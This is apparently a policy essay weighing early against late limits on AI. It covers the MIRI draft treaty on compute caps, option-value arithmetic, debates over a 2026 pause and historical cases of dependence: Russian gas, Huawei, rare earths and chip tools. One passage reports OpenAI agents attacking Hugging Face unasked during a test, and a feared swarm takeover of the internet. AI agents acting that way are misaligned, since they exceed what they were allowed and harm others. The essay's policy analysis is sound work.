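Alternatives can also disappear. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge if connecting lines use it too. Each line that adopts the common gauge therefore makes other gauges less useful. A firm that reorganises its work around AI agents may close the systems it used before, and its suppliers may stop supporting them. If a company also stops training junior programmers because AI does their work, it will have few senior ones to fall back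 on ten years later.

Political interests may be the hardest to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with a stake in its continuing have formed and obstruct control. AI already has such groups. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its listing. Once pension funds and millions of small investors own shares in such companies, a limit on AI would cost them money too.

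### What the MIRI draft agreement would limit

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed plan for acting early on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. The draft measures the size of a training run by the total calculations it takes.

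| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Unrestricted |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ calculations | Banned |
| Running more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |
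| Making AI chips | Allowed with tracking, and possibly a cap on yearly output |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Restricted |

The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and their owners could keep running them. The coalition could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

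Chips are the main point of control because few companies can make them and inspectors can find and count them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to complete 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

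That holds only if methods do not improve. If they improve threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to prevent the same capability. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, which would make the research easier to monitor.

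This is probably the weakest part of the plan. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations he examined. The draft would let anyone own that many without monitoring. Enforcement would therefore depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and a researcher with a good idea is much harder to find than a data centre.

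Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict at what point a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits may stop too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control who runs it and for what, as well as any further training. AI that could do much of the research itself might find methods that made up for a limit on hardware. By then, there would also be more chips in more places, and some states might have built secret data centres.

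They admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and suggest taking smaller steps first to build trust. They also expect that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both halted, somebody else would reach the frontier in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining formally, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

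### Why a limit on AI chips costs less than losing TSMC

A limit on AI chips would spare the makers of phones, computers, cars and machinery, who would suffer most of the damage if TSMC's supply were cut off. TSMC makes phone and AI processors with some of the same equipment, but Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell the finished chips apart because AI chips have circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

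If a limit cancelled $500 billion a year of spending on AI data centres, the direct loss would be about half a percent of world GDP. A year without Taiwan's chips would probably cost 3% to 5%, or six to ten times as much. The MIRI draft might cancel less spending, because companies could still buy chips to run existing models. Investors would lose more, but governments could phase in the limit, and it would not require a war. If they later lifted it, the fabs would still be working.

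Missed benefits could become the largest cost of a halt. If AI would otherwise add half a percent to world output every year, a ten-year halt would leave output about 5% lower by the end. That is close to Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a one-year blockade, and it would continue until AI caught up. A long halt could therefore cost more than a short cut-off. For the same length of delay, however, a halt should be much cheaper, because a cut-off would hold back AI's benefits and also do all the other damage.

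### The value of waiting for information

Economists have a precise version of the advice to wait and see. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a factory that is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60, and the firm will learn which in a year. Building now earns 10 on average. If the delay costs nothing, waiting and building only after good news earns 60 half the time, or 30 on average. The firm should wait even though building now looks profitable, and the extra 20 is the option value of waiting.

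Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that waiting to invest can be valuable when a firm can't recover what it spends, the future is uncertain and the opportunity will still be there later. An early limit on AI meets some of these conditions. Companies couldn't recover the lost revenue, researchers who changed careers might not return, and new evidence about AI's risks and benefits arrives every month.

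Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a related argument in 1974 about whether to develop wild land. Developers can build later, but nobody can fully restore the land once they have built on it. People who expect to learn more about the land's value therefore have a reason to leave it alone for now, even when development looks worthwhile on average.

The lesson is to postpone whichever step is harder to undo, which could mean restricting AI early. A government can repeal a limit on training, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied onto computers around the world. Even the MIRI draft has no provision for recalling such models. But if one country held back and another used the time to gain a lasting lead, repealing the limit wouldn't restore the first country's position. Option value therefore favours an early limit most clearly if all the leading countries take part.

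### When a pause buys the most

A pause may also achieve more if it comes when AI is close to being dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) argues for this reason that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but does now. He writes that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

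The argument for waiting is strongest if governments and companies will tolerate only a limited amount of delay. If they would accept two years of pausing in total, and a year of safety research on today's models is five times as useful as a year on the models of 2023, then starting the two-year pause in 2023 would have been a poor choice.

A government can wait until the last moment to pause AI development only if it knows when that moment is. Suppose forecasters' estimates of when AI will become dangerous have a standard deviation of two years. If the government plans to pause one year before the expected date, it will be too late about 31% of the time, compared with about 7% if it plans to pause three years before. Pausing earlier leaves researchers with less advanced models to study, but gives them a much better chance of studying them before AI becomes dangerous.

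Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the same point with a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby. Häggström thinks slowing from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger comes suddenly, but it is less fair to Amodei, who expects models to show warning signs that researchers can study along the way.

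A pause can also allow work that doesn't require advanced models. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project want an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that more time would let society deal with job losses and the concentration of power as well as safety. Lawmakers could have begun preparing for those problems in 2023.

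### Whether a pause would end in a sudden jump

Opponents of an early pause also worry that if companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while they can't train large models, they may make several years of progress in their first training runs afterwards. Researchers would then see fewer of the stages in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If governments banned only large training runs for three years, while compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute could grow about 475-fold. If they also kept the stock of chips constant, and methods improved at half speed, it would grow about fivefold, or about ten months of normal progress.

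Even the larger jump would leave AI no further ahead than it would have been without a pause. The world would have gained three years but lost the chance to adapt gradually. Governments could restore that chance by raising the limit in steps, for instance eightfold a year, which is roughly the normal pace. But companies with huge numbers of idle or underused chips would press governments to go faster, and any country that left the agreement could train a far more powerful model than it could have before.

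Scher and colleagues worry about this too. Their draft would let the United States and China cap the yearly output of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and slightly expand approved uses. It would also let existing chips stay in service, because they provide useful AI. If governments destroyed those chips and closed the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips and factories means countries give up less under the agreement, but it leaves less time to react if someone cheats.

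### How likely the need has to be

A simple calculation combines these arguments. Suppose limiting a technology early costs 10, in any unit, and limiting it late costs 40. Suppose also that a government that waits will learn for certain whether a limit is necessary, and that a late limit always works. If *p* is the chance that a limit will prove necessary, waiting costs 40*p* on average. Acting early is cheaper when 40*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 25%.

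But late action could fail. If it fails one time in five and failure costs 200, the average cost of late action when it is needed rises to 80 (40 + 0.2 × 200). The government should then act early if the chance of needing to act exceeds 12.5%.

Early action can also fail. If it works with probability *q*, and the government can still act late when it doesn't, the threshold must be divided by *q*. An early limit may also lose its effect, as a limit on chips would when methods improved, and the government would then have to pay to renew it.

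| Early action | Threshold if late action always works | Threshold if late action fails one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and costs 10 once | 25% | 12.5% |
| Works half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Works, but the government has to pay for it three times | 75% | 37.5% |
| Works half the time, and the government has to pay three times | Never worthwhile | 75% |

The table's figures apply only if the government notices when an early limit has failed. If it trusts a failed limit and misses the chance to act late, it suffers the full loss of 200. In that case, an early limit that works less than 60% of the time is worse than no early limit, however likely the danger is.

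Other changes matter less. If late action comes ten years from now and the government discounts future costs at 3% a year, the 25% threshold rises to about a third. The threshold falls if waiting doesn't settle whether a limit is needed. For example, if a government that waits would mistakenly impose a late limit in a tenth of the cases where none was needed, the 12.5% threshold would fall to about 8%.

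Scher and colleagues have much larger losses in mind. If the loss from failure were 10,000 instead of 200, the threshold would fall from 12.5% to about half a percent, far below the 10% risk they consider unacceptable. But an early limit could also lead to losses that large. If it added one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as a hostile government using AI to gain permanent control of the world, the expected loss from acting early would be 110 and the threshold would rise to just over 5%. So people who agree on the danger of superintelligence can still disagree about a limit if they have different views of what rivals would do.

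All these numbers are invented. Past restrictions on gas, telecoms equipment, minerals and chipmaking machines give some evidence of how costs change over time, but the chance that a limit on AI will prove necessary is a matter of judgement.

### The argument over slowing AI in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries and eventually an agreement that included China.

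Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes new laws but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial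 training of its next model by at least six weeks. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

Häggström considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei himself thinks would help. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep using older models for research during each wait.

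China's response matters more for longer waits. An American lead of six or seven months could absorb a six-week delay and several short waits, but not an 18-month delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills that Amodei recommends for restraining it. Tighter export controls could lengthen the lead but would also make China harder to persuade to join a limit, as the Global Times's reaction suggests.

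Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, and Casar said in a post quoted by Common Dreams that AI too powerful for people to control has to be illegal. Karpf objects less to the speed than to who sets it. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

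A letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asks for the ability to slow AI down, an alternative to both limiting it immediately and simply waiting. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. He writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signatories mostly still want fast progress and want to avoid only an extreme acceleration.

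Suppose, in the earlier example, that preparing to act costs 2 now, halves the cost of a late limit to 20 and halves its chance of failure to one in ten. If *p* is the chance that a limit will prove necessary, preparing costs 2 + 40*p* on average, compared with 80*p* for waiting unprepared and 10 for acting early. Preparing is therefore the best choice if *p* is between 5% and 20%, while waiting is better below that range and acting early is better above it.

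Preparation takes time too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal mechanisms for monitoring AI chips remotely, secure enough to resist a government that secretly tried to cheat. Less secure versions might take only months. Governments that began this work only after a clear warning might have to send inspectors into every large data centre, or order operators to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

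## What happened with Russian gas, Huawei equipment, rare earths and chip-making machines

Some economists expected Germany to lose 12% of its output if it lost Russian gas. Russia cut off the gas in 2022, and later estimates of the loss run from about 1% to 4% of a year's GDP. This is the best evidence that ending a dependence late can cost much less than people fear. The other three cases are less comforting. American networks needed more than two and a half times as much money to replace their Huawei equipment as the government first estimated. Carmakers stopped production lines in 2025 because they couldn't get Chinese rare earths. China stocked up on chip-making machines before Western governments restricted them.

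### Forty years of warnings about Russian gas

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union planned a pipeline from Siberia that could bring Western Europe nearly 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year for 25 years, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*. Europe would gain jobs, several billion dollars in equipment orders and a fairly stable supply. But the CIA's *Growing West European Dependence on Natural Gas From the USSR* warned that Moscow would gain leverage. According to a 1982 US intelligence estimate quoted by RFE/RL, Soviet leaders expected Europe's dependence on Soviet gas to become "a permanent factor" in European decisions about East and West.

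West Germany already got about a fifth of its gas from the Soviet Union. *Siberian Gas Pipeline*, a paper in the CIA's archive, reports that the CIA forecast a 29% share for 1990 and the European Economic Community forecast 34%. Either share would have met only 6% or 7% of the country's total energy needs. American officials told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1981) that they had offered coal and nuclear technology instead.

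Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was Europe's second clear warning. Lithuania, which had bought all its gas from Russia, began using a rented floating terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) that year. The rent was about $70 million a year, or 0.15% of Lithuania's GDP. In April 2022, Lithuania became the first EU country to stop buying Russian gas altogether.

Germany did the opposite. In 2015 European energy companies agreed with Russia's Gazprom to build another pipeline, Nord Stream 2, and a subsidiary of the German chemical company BASF gave Gazprom control of Germany's largest gas store. Germany still had no LNG terminal when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It relied on Russia for about 55% of its gas, and this Russian gas met roughly 15% of its energy needs.

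The cost of acting earlier can only be estimated roughly. Germany was using about 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of Russian gas a year. If other gas had cost €5 more per megawatt-hour, a premium of at least a quarter over the market price at the start of 2021, replacing all the Russian gas would have cost an extra €2.5 billion a year. From 2015 to 2021, that adds up to €17.5 billion, or about 0.45% of one year's GDP. If Germany had refused Siberian gas from 1984, when it began to arrive, and had needed to replace half as much a year on average, the extra cost by 2021 would have been about €48 billion, or 1.2% of one year's GDP.

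### What economists forecast for Germany

Less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Other forecasts were much more pessimistic.

| Forecast loss of output | Who made or paid for it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 3% | Bachmann and colleagues, mostly academic economists |
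| 5.1% | The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank |
| 6% | IMK, a research institute financed by trade unions |
| 8% to 12% | The economist Tom Krebs, for the German trade union federation |
| 12.7% | Prognos, a consultancy, for a business association |

The chief executive of BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work, and Germany kept importing Russian gas.

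Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, who had taken part in the debate, later judged the forecasts in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). They trace much of the disagreement to the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily the economy can replace gas with other things. If the elasticity is zero, a 20% fall in gas supply reduces production by 20%, because a fifth of the workers and machines that depend on gas are left idle. At an elasticity of only 0.05, production falls by 2.7%.

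This is because gas makes up only about 1% of Germany's spending. If *g* is the fraction of the gas supply that remains and the elasticity is 0.05, output as a fraction of normal is (0.01*g*⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19). This is 0.973 when *g* is 0.8, but only 0.64, a loss of 36%, when *g* is 0.5. So a little flexibility nearly cancels the effect of a moderate shortage but helps much less in a severe one. Germany stood to lose more than half its gas, so the forecasts of small losses could be right only if it found much of the missing gas elsewhere.

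Factory managers who said they couldn't do without gas were often right that their own machines needed it. But a country can replace gas in ways that a single factory can't, for example by importing the products that take the most gas to make. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany and brought in ammonia from abroad, including from its own plant in the United States. Replacing gas also gets easier with time. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did so within months.

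### What the loss of the gas cost

Russia reduced deliveries through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. From July to March, German industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years and households used 17% less. Extra imports from other countries equalled about a third of Germany's previous consumption. Norway supplied nearly half of these imports, and most of the rest was LNG that came through ports in neighbouring countries. Germany's new LNG terminals provided only about 3% of previous consumption, because the first one didn't open until December.

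Production of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole hardly shrank. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues point out that these figures don't show what would have happened with Russian gas. Still, the 12% forecast could be right only if the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12%.

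Krebs, who had made the 12% forecast, and Weber are more pessimistic in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024). They estimate that the energy crisis caused a loss of 4% of GDP in one year, similar to the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. They also found that in early 2024 GDP was 7% below its pre-pandemic trend and real wages were 10% below theirs.

The 4% figure covers the whole energy crisis, including the worldwide rise in prices, and not just Germany's loss of Russian supplies. The 7% gap also includes any lasting damage from the pandemic. However, when people pay more for heating, they buy less of everything else, and other firms lose sales and jobs. Moll and colleagues admit that their original forecast left out this important effect. The true loss may therefore be near the top of their range or slightly above it. Even 4% is a third of Krebs's worst-case prediction.

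GDP also leaves out part of the cost. According to Bruegel's dataset *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis* (2021, last updated in 2023), Germany set aside €158 billion, about 4% of a year's GDP, to protect households and firms from high energy prices. Most of this moved the cost from energy users to taxpayers, so it can't be added to the lost output. Other countries also bore some of the cost, because European buyers paid extremely high prices to attract LNG that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Asia imported 8% less LNG in 2022, though Moll and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that fall the prices caused.

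The design of the German aid helped keep the losses down. Suppose a household had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government paid it the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past use, or €1,040, however much gas it now burned. The household therefore still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it didn't use, rather than the 12 cents it would have saved under a 12-cent price cap. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) stresses that the low forecasts assumed governments would preserve such incentives, and that there are plenty of examples of governments that didn't.

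### Whether Germany could have stopped earlier in 2022

Krebs and Weber think the decision to keep importing Russian gas was part of a successful strategy for avoiding a shortage that winter. If they are right, the gloomy forecasts were never properly tested, because they assumed an immediate stop to imports. EconPol Europe's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent* (2022) reports that Karen Pittel, who had worked on *What if?*, wanted Germany to start saving gas at once, even without an embargo, to avoid harder adjustments later.

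Moll and colleagues checked the claim by subtracting Russian imports from Germany's stored gas. Germany had about 160 TWh in storage at the end of the winter and had imported about 100 TWh from Russia since April. Without those imports, it would still have had about 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity.

The margin was thinner than this suggests. By the paper's own figures, Germany would have used about 61 TWh more gas in a year as cold as 2021, enough to empty its gas stores. Germans could have prevented that by using less, since each further 2% cut in yearly consumption saves about 20 TWh. Germany could therefore probably have survived an April cut-off, but ministers deciding in March couldn't know how cold the winter would be.

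Good luck doesn't explain the outcome. Mild weather accounted for only 18 TWh of the 142 TWh that Germany saved in 2022. Over the same period, Europe was short of electricity because French nuclear reactors were under repair and drought had cut hydroelectric output, and a fire closed a large American LNG plant for eight months.

If the €5 premium is about right, buying other gas for seven years after 2014 would have paid for itself by preventing a ninth of a 4% loss, or nearly half of a 1% loss. It couldn't have prevented all of the loss, because Germany's neighbours would still have needed replacement gas and driven up the price. Refusing the gas in 1984 looks much less attractive, because it would have cost about as much as the lower estimates of the eventual damage, and Germany didn't need the protection for 38 years.

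The strongest argument for having acted earlier concerns the war in Ukraine and has little to do with German GDP. Russia earned record export revenues in 2022 and spent part of them on the war. Moll and colleagues think fear of losing the gas made Germany more cautious about helping Ukraine than it had to be.

### Huawei in Britain and the United States

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a major supplier in 2005. Critics feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on or disable the network. At that point, British operators could have bought from rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia at a higher price, but they kept installing Huawei equipment for 15 years.

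According to Computer Weekly's *UK comms industry counts the cost of Huawei tech ban*, the UK government limited Huawei in January 2020 to the outer part of the 5G network, which connects phones to masts. In July it ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027. The minister, Oliver Dowden, gave the costs in a statement recorded in the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020).

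| Decision | Delay to 5G | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of January 2020 | 1 year | Up to £1 billion |
| Ban on new purchases, July 2020 | 1 further year | Up to £500 million more |
| Removal by 2027 | Some further delay | Hundreds of millions more |
| Total | 2 to 3 years | Up to £2 billion |

The cost doubled in six months, but mainly because the July decision was stricter. Dowden told MPs that American sanctions on Huawei were what had changed since January, according to Hansard's *UK Telecommunications* (2020). The sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British security officials felt they could no longer vouch for equipment made with replacements.

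Two billion pounds was about 0.1% of Britain's GDP, and operators could spread it over seven years. Days earlier, BT and Vodafone had told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years, and preferably seven, to remove the equipment, and that going faster would leave customers without a signal. Much of the equipment would have reached the end of its life by 2027 anyway.

Outsiders can't check the estimates. Warman (2020), a junior minister, refused to publish the modelling because it contained commercially sensitive information. The forecast delay may have been too long, since by 2023 most of the population had access to basic 5G, which the government had aimed to achieve by 2027. But coverage might have grown even faster with Huawei.

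Some American companies avoided Huawei early and others didn't, so comparing them is close to an experiment. The largest US carriers mostly avoided its equipment after pressure from Washington around 2010. In 2012, a congressional committee publicly advised all American companies to do the same. Small rural carriers kept buying because Huawei was cheap, and in 2020 Congress required them to remove the equipment at public expense.

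In September 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that removing and replacing the equipment would cost $1.84 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved $4.98 billion. The FCC could pay each carrier only about 40% of its approved costs until Congress provided the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. Before then, some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks.

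The final bill is less than 0.02% of American GDP, so even a large overrun did little national harm. It was serious for the carriers involved, because they had few customers to share the cost and had to finish within about a year of receiving the money unless they got an extension. The big carriers had no comparable bill, but they had paid more for their equipment. Without knowing how much more, nobody can say which group spent less overall.

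### Rare earths after the scare of 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and wind turbines. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had hit two Japanese coastguard ships, and China's rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. China had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer, and by mid-2011 the prices of several rare earths had risen about tenfold.

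Japan's government quickly set aside about ¥100 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, for recycling, stockpiles, substitutes and new mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for long-term supply. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

Other countries did much less. High prices drew money into new mines, then prices collapsed as buyers found ways to use less and illegal Chinese mines kept producing. Molycorp, which had reopened the only large American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The mine later restarted under new owners but sent its ore to China for refining. Lynas nearly failed too, and survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased its loan terms when a private investor would have had good reason to pull out.

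China used its position again in April 2025, when it responded to President Trump's tariff increases by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week, and some European parts makers shut production lines. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan, even though the country had spent 15 years preparing.

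Japan had prepared with the wrong metals for this crisis, because Lynas produced mainly light rare earths, such as neodymium, and the new controls mostly covered heavy ones. Carmakers add small amounts of two of the heavy ones, dysprosium and terbium, to magnets that must work at high temperatures. China still refined nearly all of both, and Lynas separated its first commercial dysprosium only in May 2025.

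Acting late has cost the United States far more than Japan spent on its original programme. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now owns the American mine. It also guaranteed the company $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was roughly $60. If the company sold 6,000 tonnes a year and the market price didn't change, the guarantee would cost $300 million a year.

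Washington also made concessions. It lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments, and in November it suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China in turn suspended a second, broader set of rare-earth controls for a year. A government that depends on a rival's exports has less freedom to restrict its own, and a dollar figure doesn't capture that loss.

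### Chip-making machines for China

With chip-making machines, Western governments restricted sales rather than giving up a supply. They lost exports and had to worry about how much a late restriction could still achieve.

SMIC ordered one EUV machine from ASML in 2018 for about $120 million. The US government pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and the export licence lapsed in 2019 before ASML delivered the machine. The order was worth about 1% of ASML's sales that year, and other customers wanted all the EUV machines it could make. The cost to ASML rose later, because Chinese foundries would surely have bought many more machines.

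This small early sacrifice has kept SMIC without EUV machines for seven years. The ban also gave China a strong reason to develop its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

Governments waited much longer to restrict older lithography machines. The United States restricted exports of American equipment to advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. The Dutch government announced its own controls on the more advanced of ASML's older machines in March 2023. It began to require licences that September but let some deliveries continue until the end of the year.

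Chinese companies used the time to buy equipment. They accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022, 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first half of 2024. ASML attributed part of the rise to old orders it hadn't been able to fill sooner, and much of the equipment was for ordinary, unrestricted chips. But China's spending on chip-making equipment of all kinds rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Many of the older machines can also make advanced chips if a foundry prints the finest layers in several passes, as SMIC did for Huawei's 2023 phone processor.

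The restriction cost the sellers less than they expected. The American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials each warned in late 2022 that they could lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in the following year. Both sold more to China in their 2024 financial years than in 2022, because Chinese customers bought large numbers of the machines that the late controls still allowed. Those sales limited the toolmakers' losses but also weakened the controls.

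### What made leaving cheap or expensive

| Dependence | Replacement | Stocks | Notice | Could buyers replace it piece by piece? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany on Russian gas | The same fuel from other countries, at a high price | Storage for about a quarter of a year's use | Two and a half months from the first big cuts to the stop, in summer | Yes, one cargo at a time |
| Britain on Huawei | Ericsson and Nokia | None needed, because installed equipment kept working | Seven years | Yes, one mast at a time |
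| Carmakers on heavy rare earths | Almost none outside China | Weeks or months | None | No, because a motor needs the complete magnet |
| China on Western chip-making machines | None for EUV; Chinese makers for some other tools | Machines bought in advance | Months for older machines | Partly |

How easily buyers could replace the lost supply mattered most. Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, so Germany had to find and buy more of it but didn't have to redesign anything. Dysprosium has no equally good substitute in motors that run hot, which makes it another "golden screw", like the chip that controls a car's brakes. Germany, which was spending tens of billions of euros a year on gas, lost a few per cent of its output, whereas lacking a few grams of a metal like dysprosium could stop an assembly line.

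Stockpiles helped when new supply was on its way. Germany's stored gas carried it through the winter while companies chartered LNG tankers and built terminals. A carmaker with a two-month stock of magnets would still have had to halt production when they ran out, unless China had issued export licences by then.

British operators had seven years to remove Huawei's equipment, so they could replace much of it when they would have bought new equipment anyway. Similar notice gave Chinese foundries a chance to buy the chip-making machines that Western governments wanted to keep from them. Announcing plans early therefore helps a government that is ending its own dependence on a technology, but a government trying to keep a technology from others does better to act before announcing.

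The effect of a restriction also depends on whether the product keeps working after the supply stops. Gas can be burned only once, so an embargo takes effect as soon as stores run low. A lithography machine can work for decades, although it needs spare parts and skilled maintenance. Each year of sales before a restriction therefore leaves the buyer with more equipment it can keep using afterward.

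### Early restrictions that nobody needed

These four cases are a biased sample. People study Russian gas and rare earths because the dependence went wrong, and seldom study the many foreign suppliers who caused no trouble. Suppose governments have 100 such dependencies, 10 of which will go wrong, and restricting one costs 1 if done early or 5 if done late. Restricting all 100 early costs 100, while waiting and restricting only the 10 that go wrong costs 50. But a historian who looked only at those 10 would find that early action would have cost 10 instead of 50, and might recommend it everywhere.

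There is also a bias in the other direction, because an early restriction that works prevents the harm that would have justified it, and people may conclude that they never needed it. For example, nobody can observe what China would have done with EUV machines. Forecasts made during a crisis are also distorted, because governments ask the companies that would lose most. The highest estimates for Germany came from studies paid for by business and unions, and BASF announced within weeks that its main German plant could run on half its usual gas.

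President Reagan tried to stop the Siberian gas pipeline early, but his restrictions cost money and achieved little. He had urged the West German and French leaders to give up the project, mainly because Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, he banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made turbines under American licences.

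The European governments refused to comply with the sanctions and told their companies to honour the contracts. A second Congressional Research Service paper (1982) reports that the Soviet Union announced a gas turbine of its own and that the German distributor Ruhrgas still expected its gas on schedule in 1984. At a Joint Economic Committee hearing, the chairman, Henry Reuss, said the sanctions had no clear legal basis and that nobody had set conditions for lifting them (*Soviet pipeline sanctions*, 1982).

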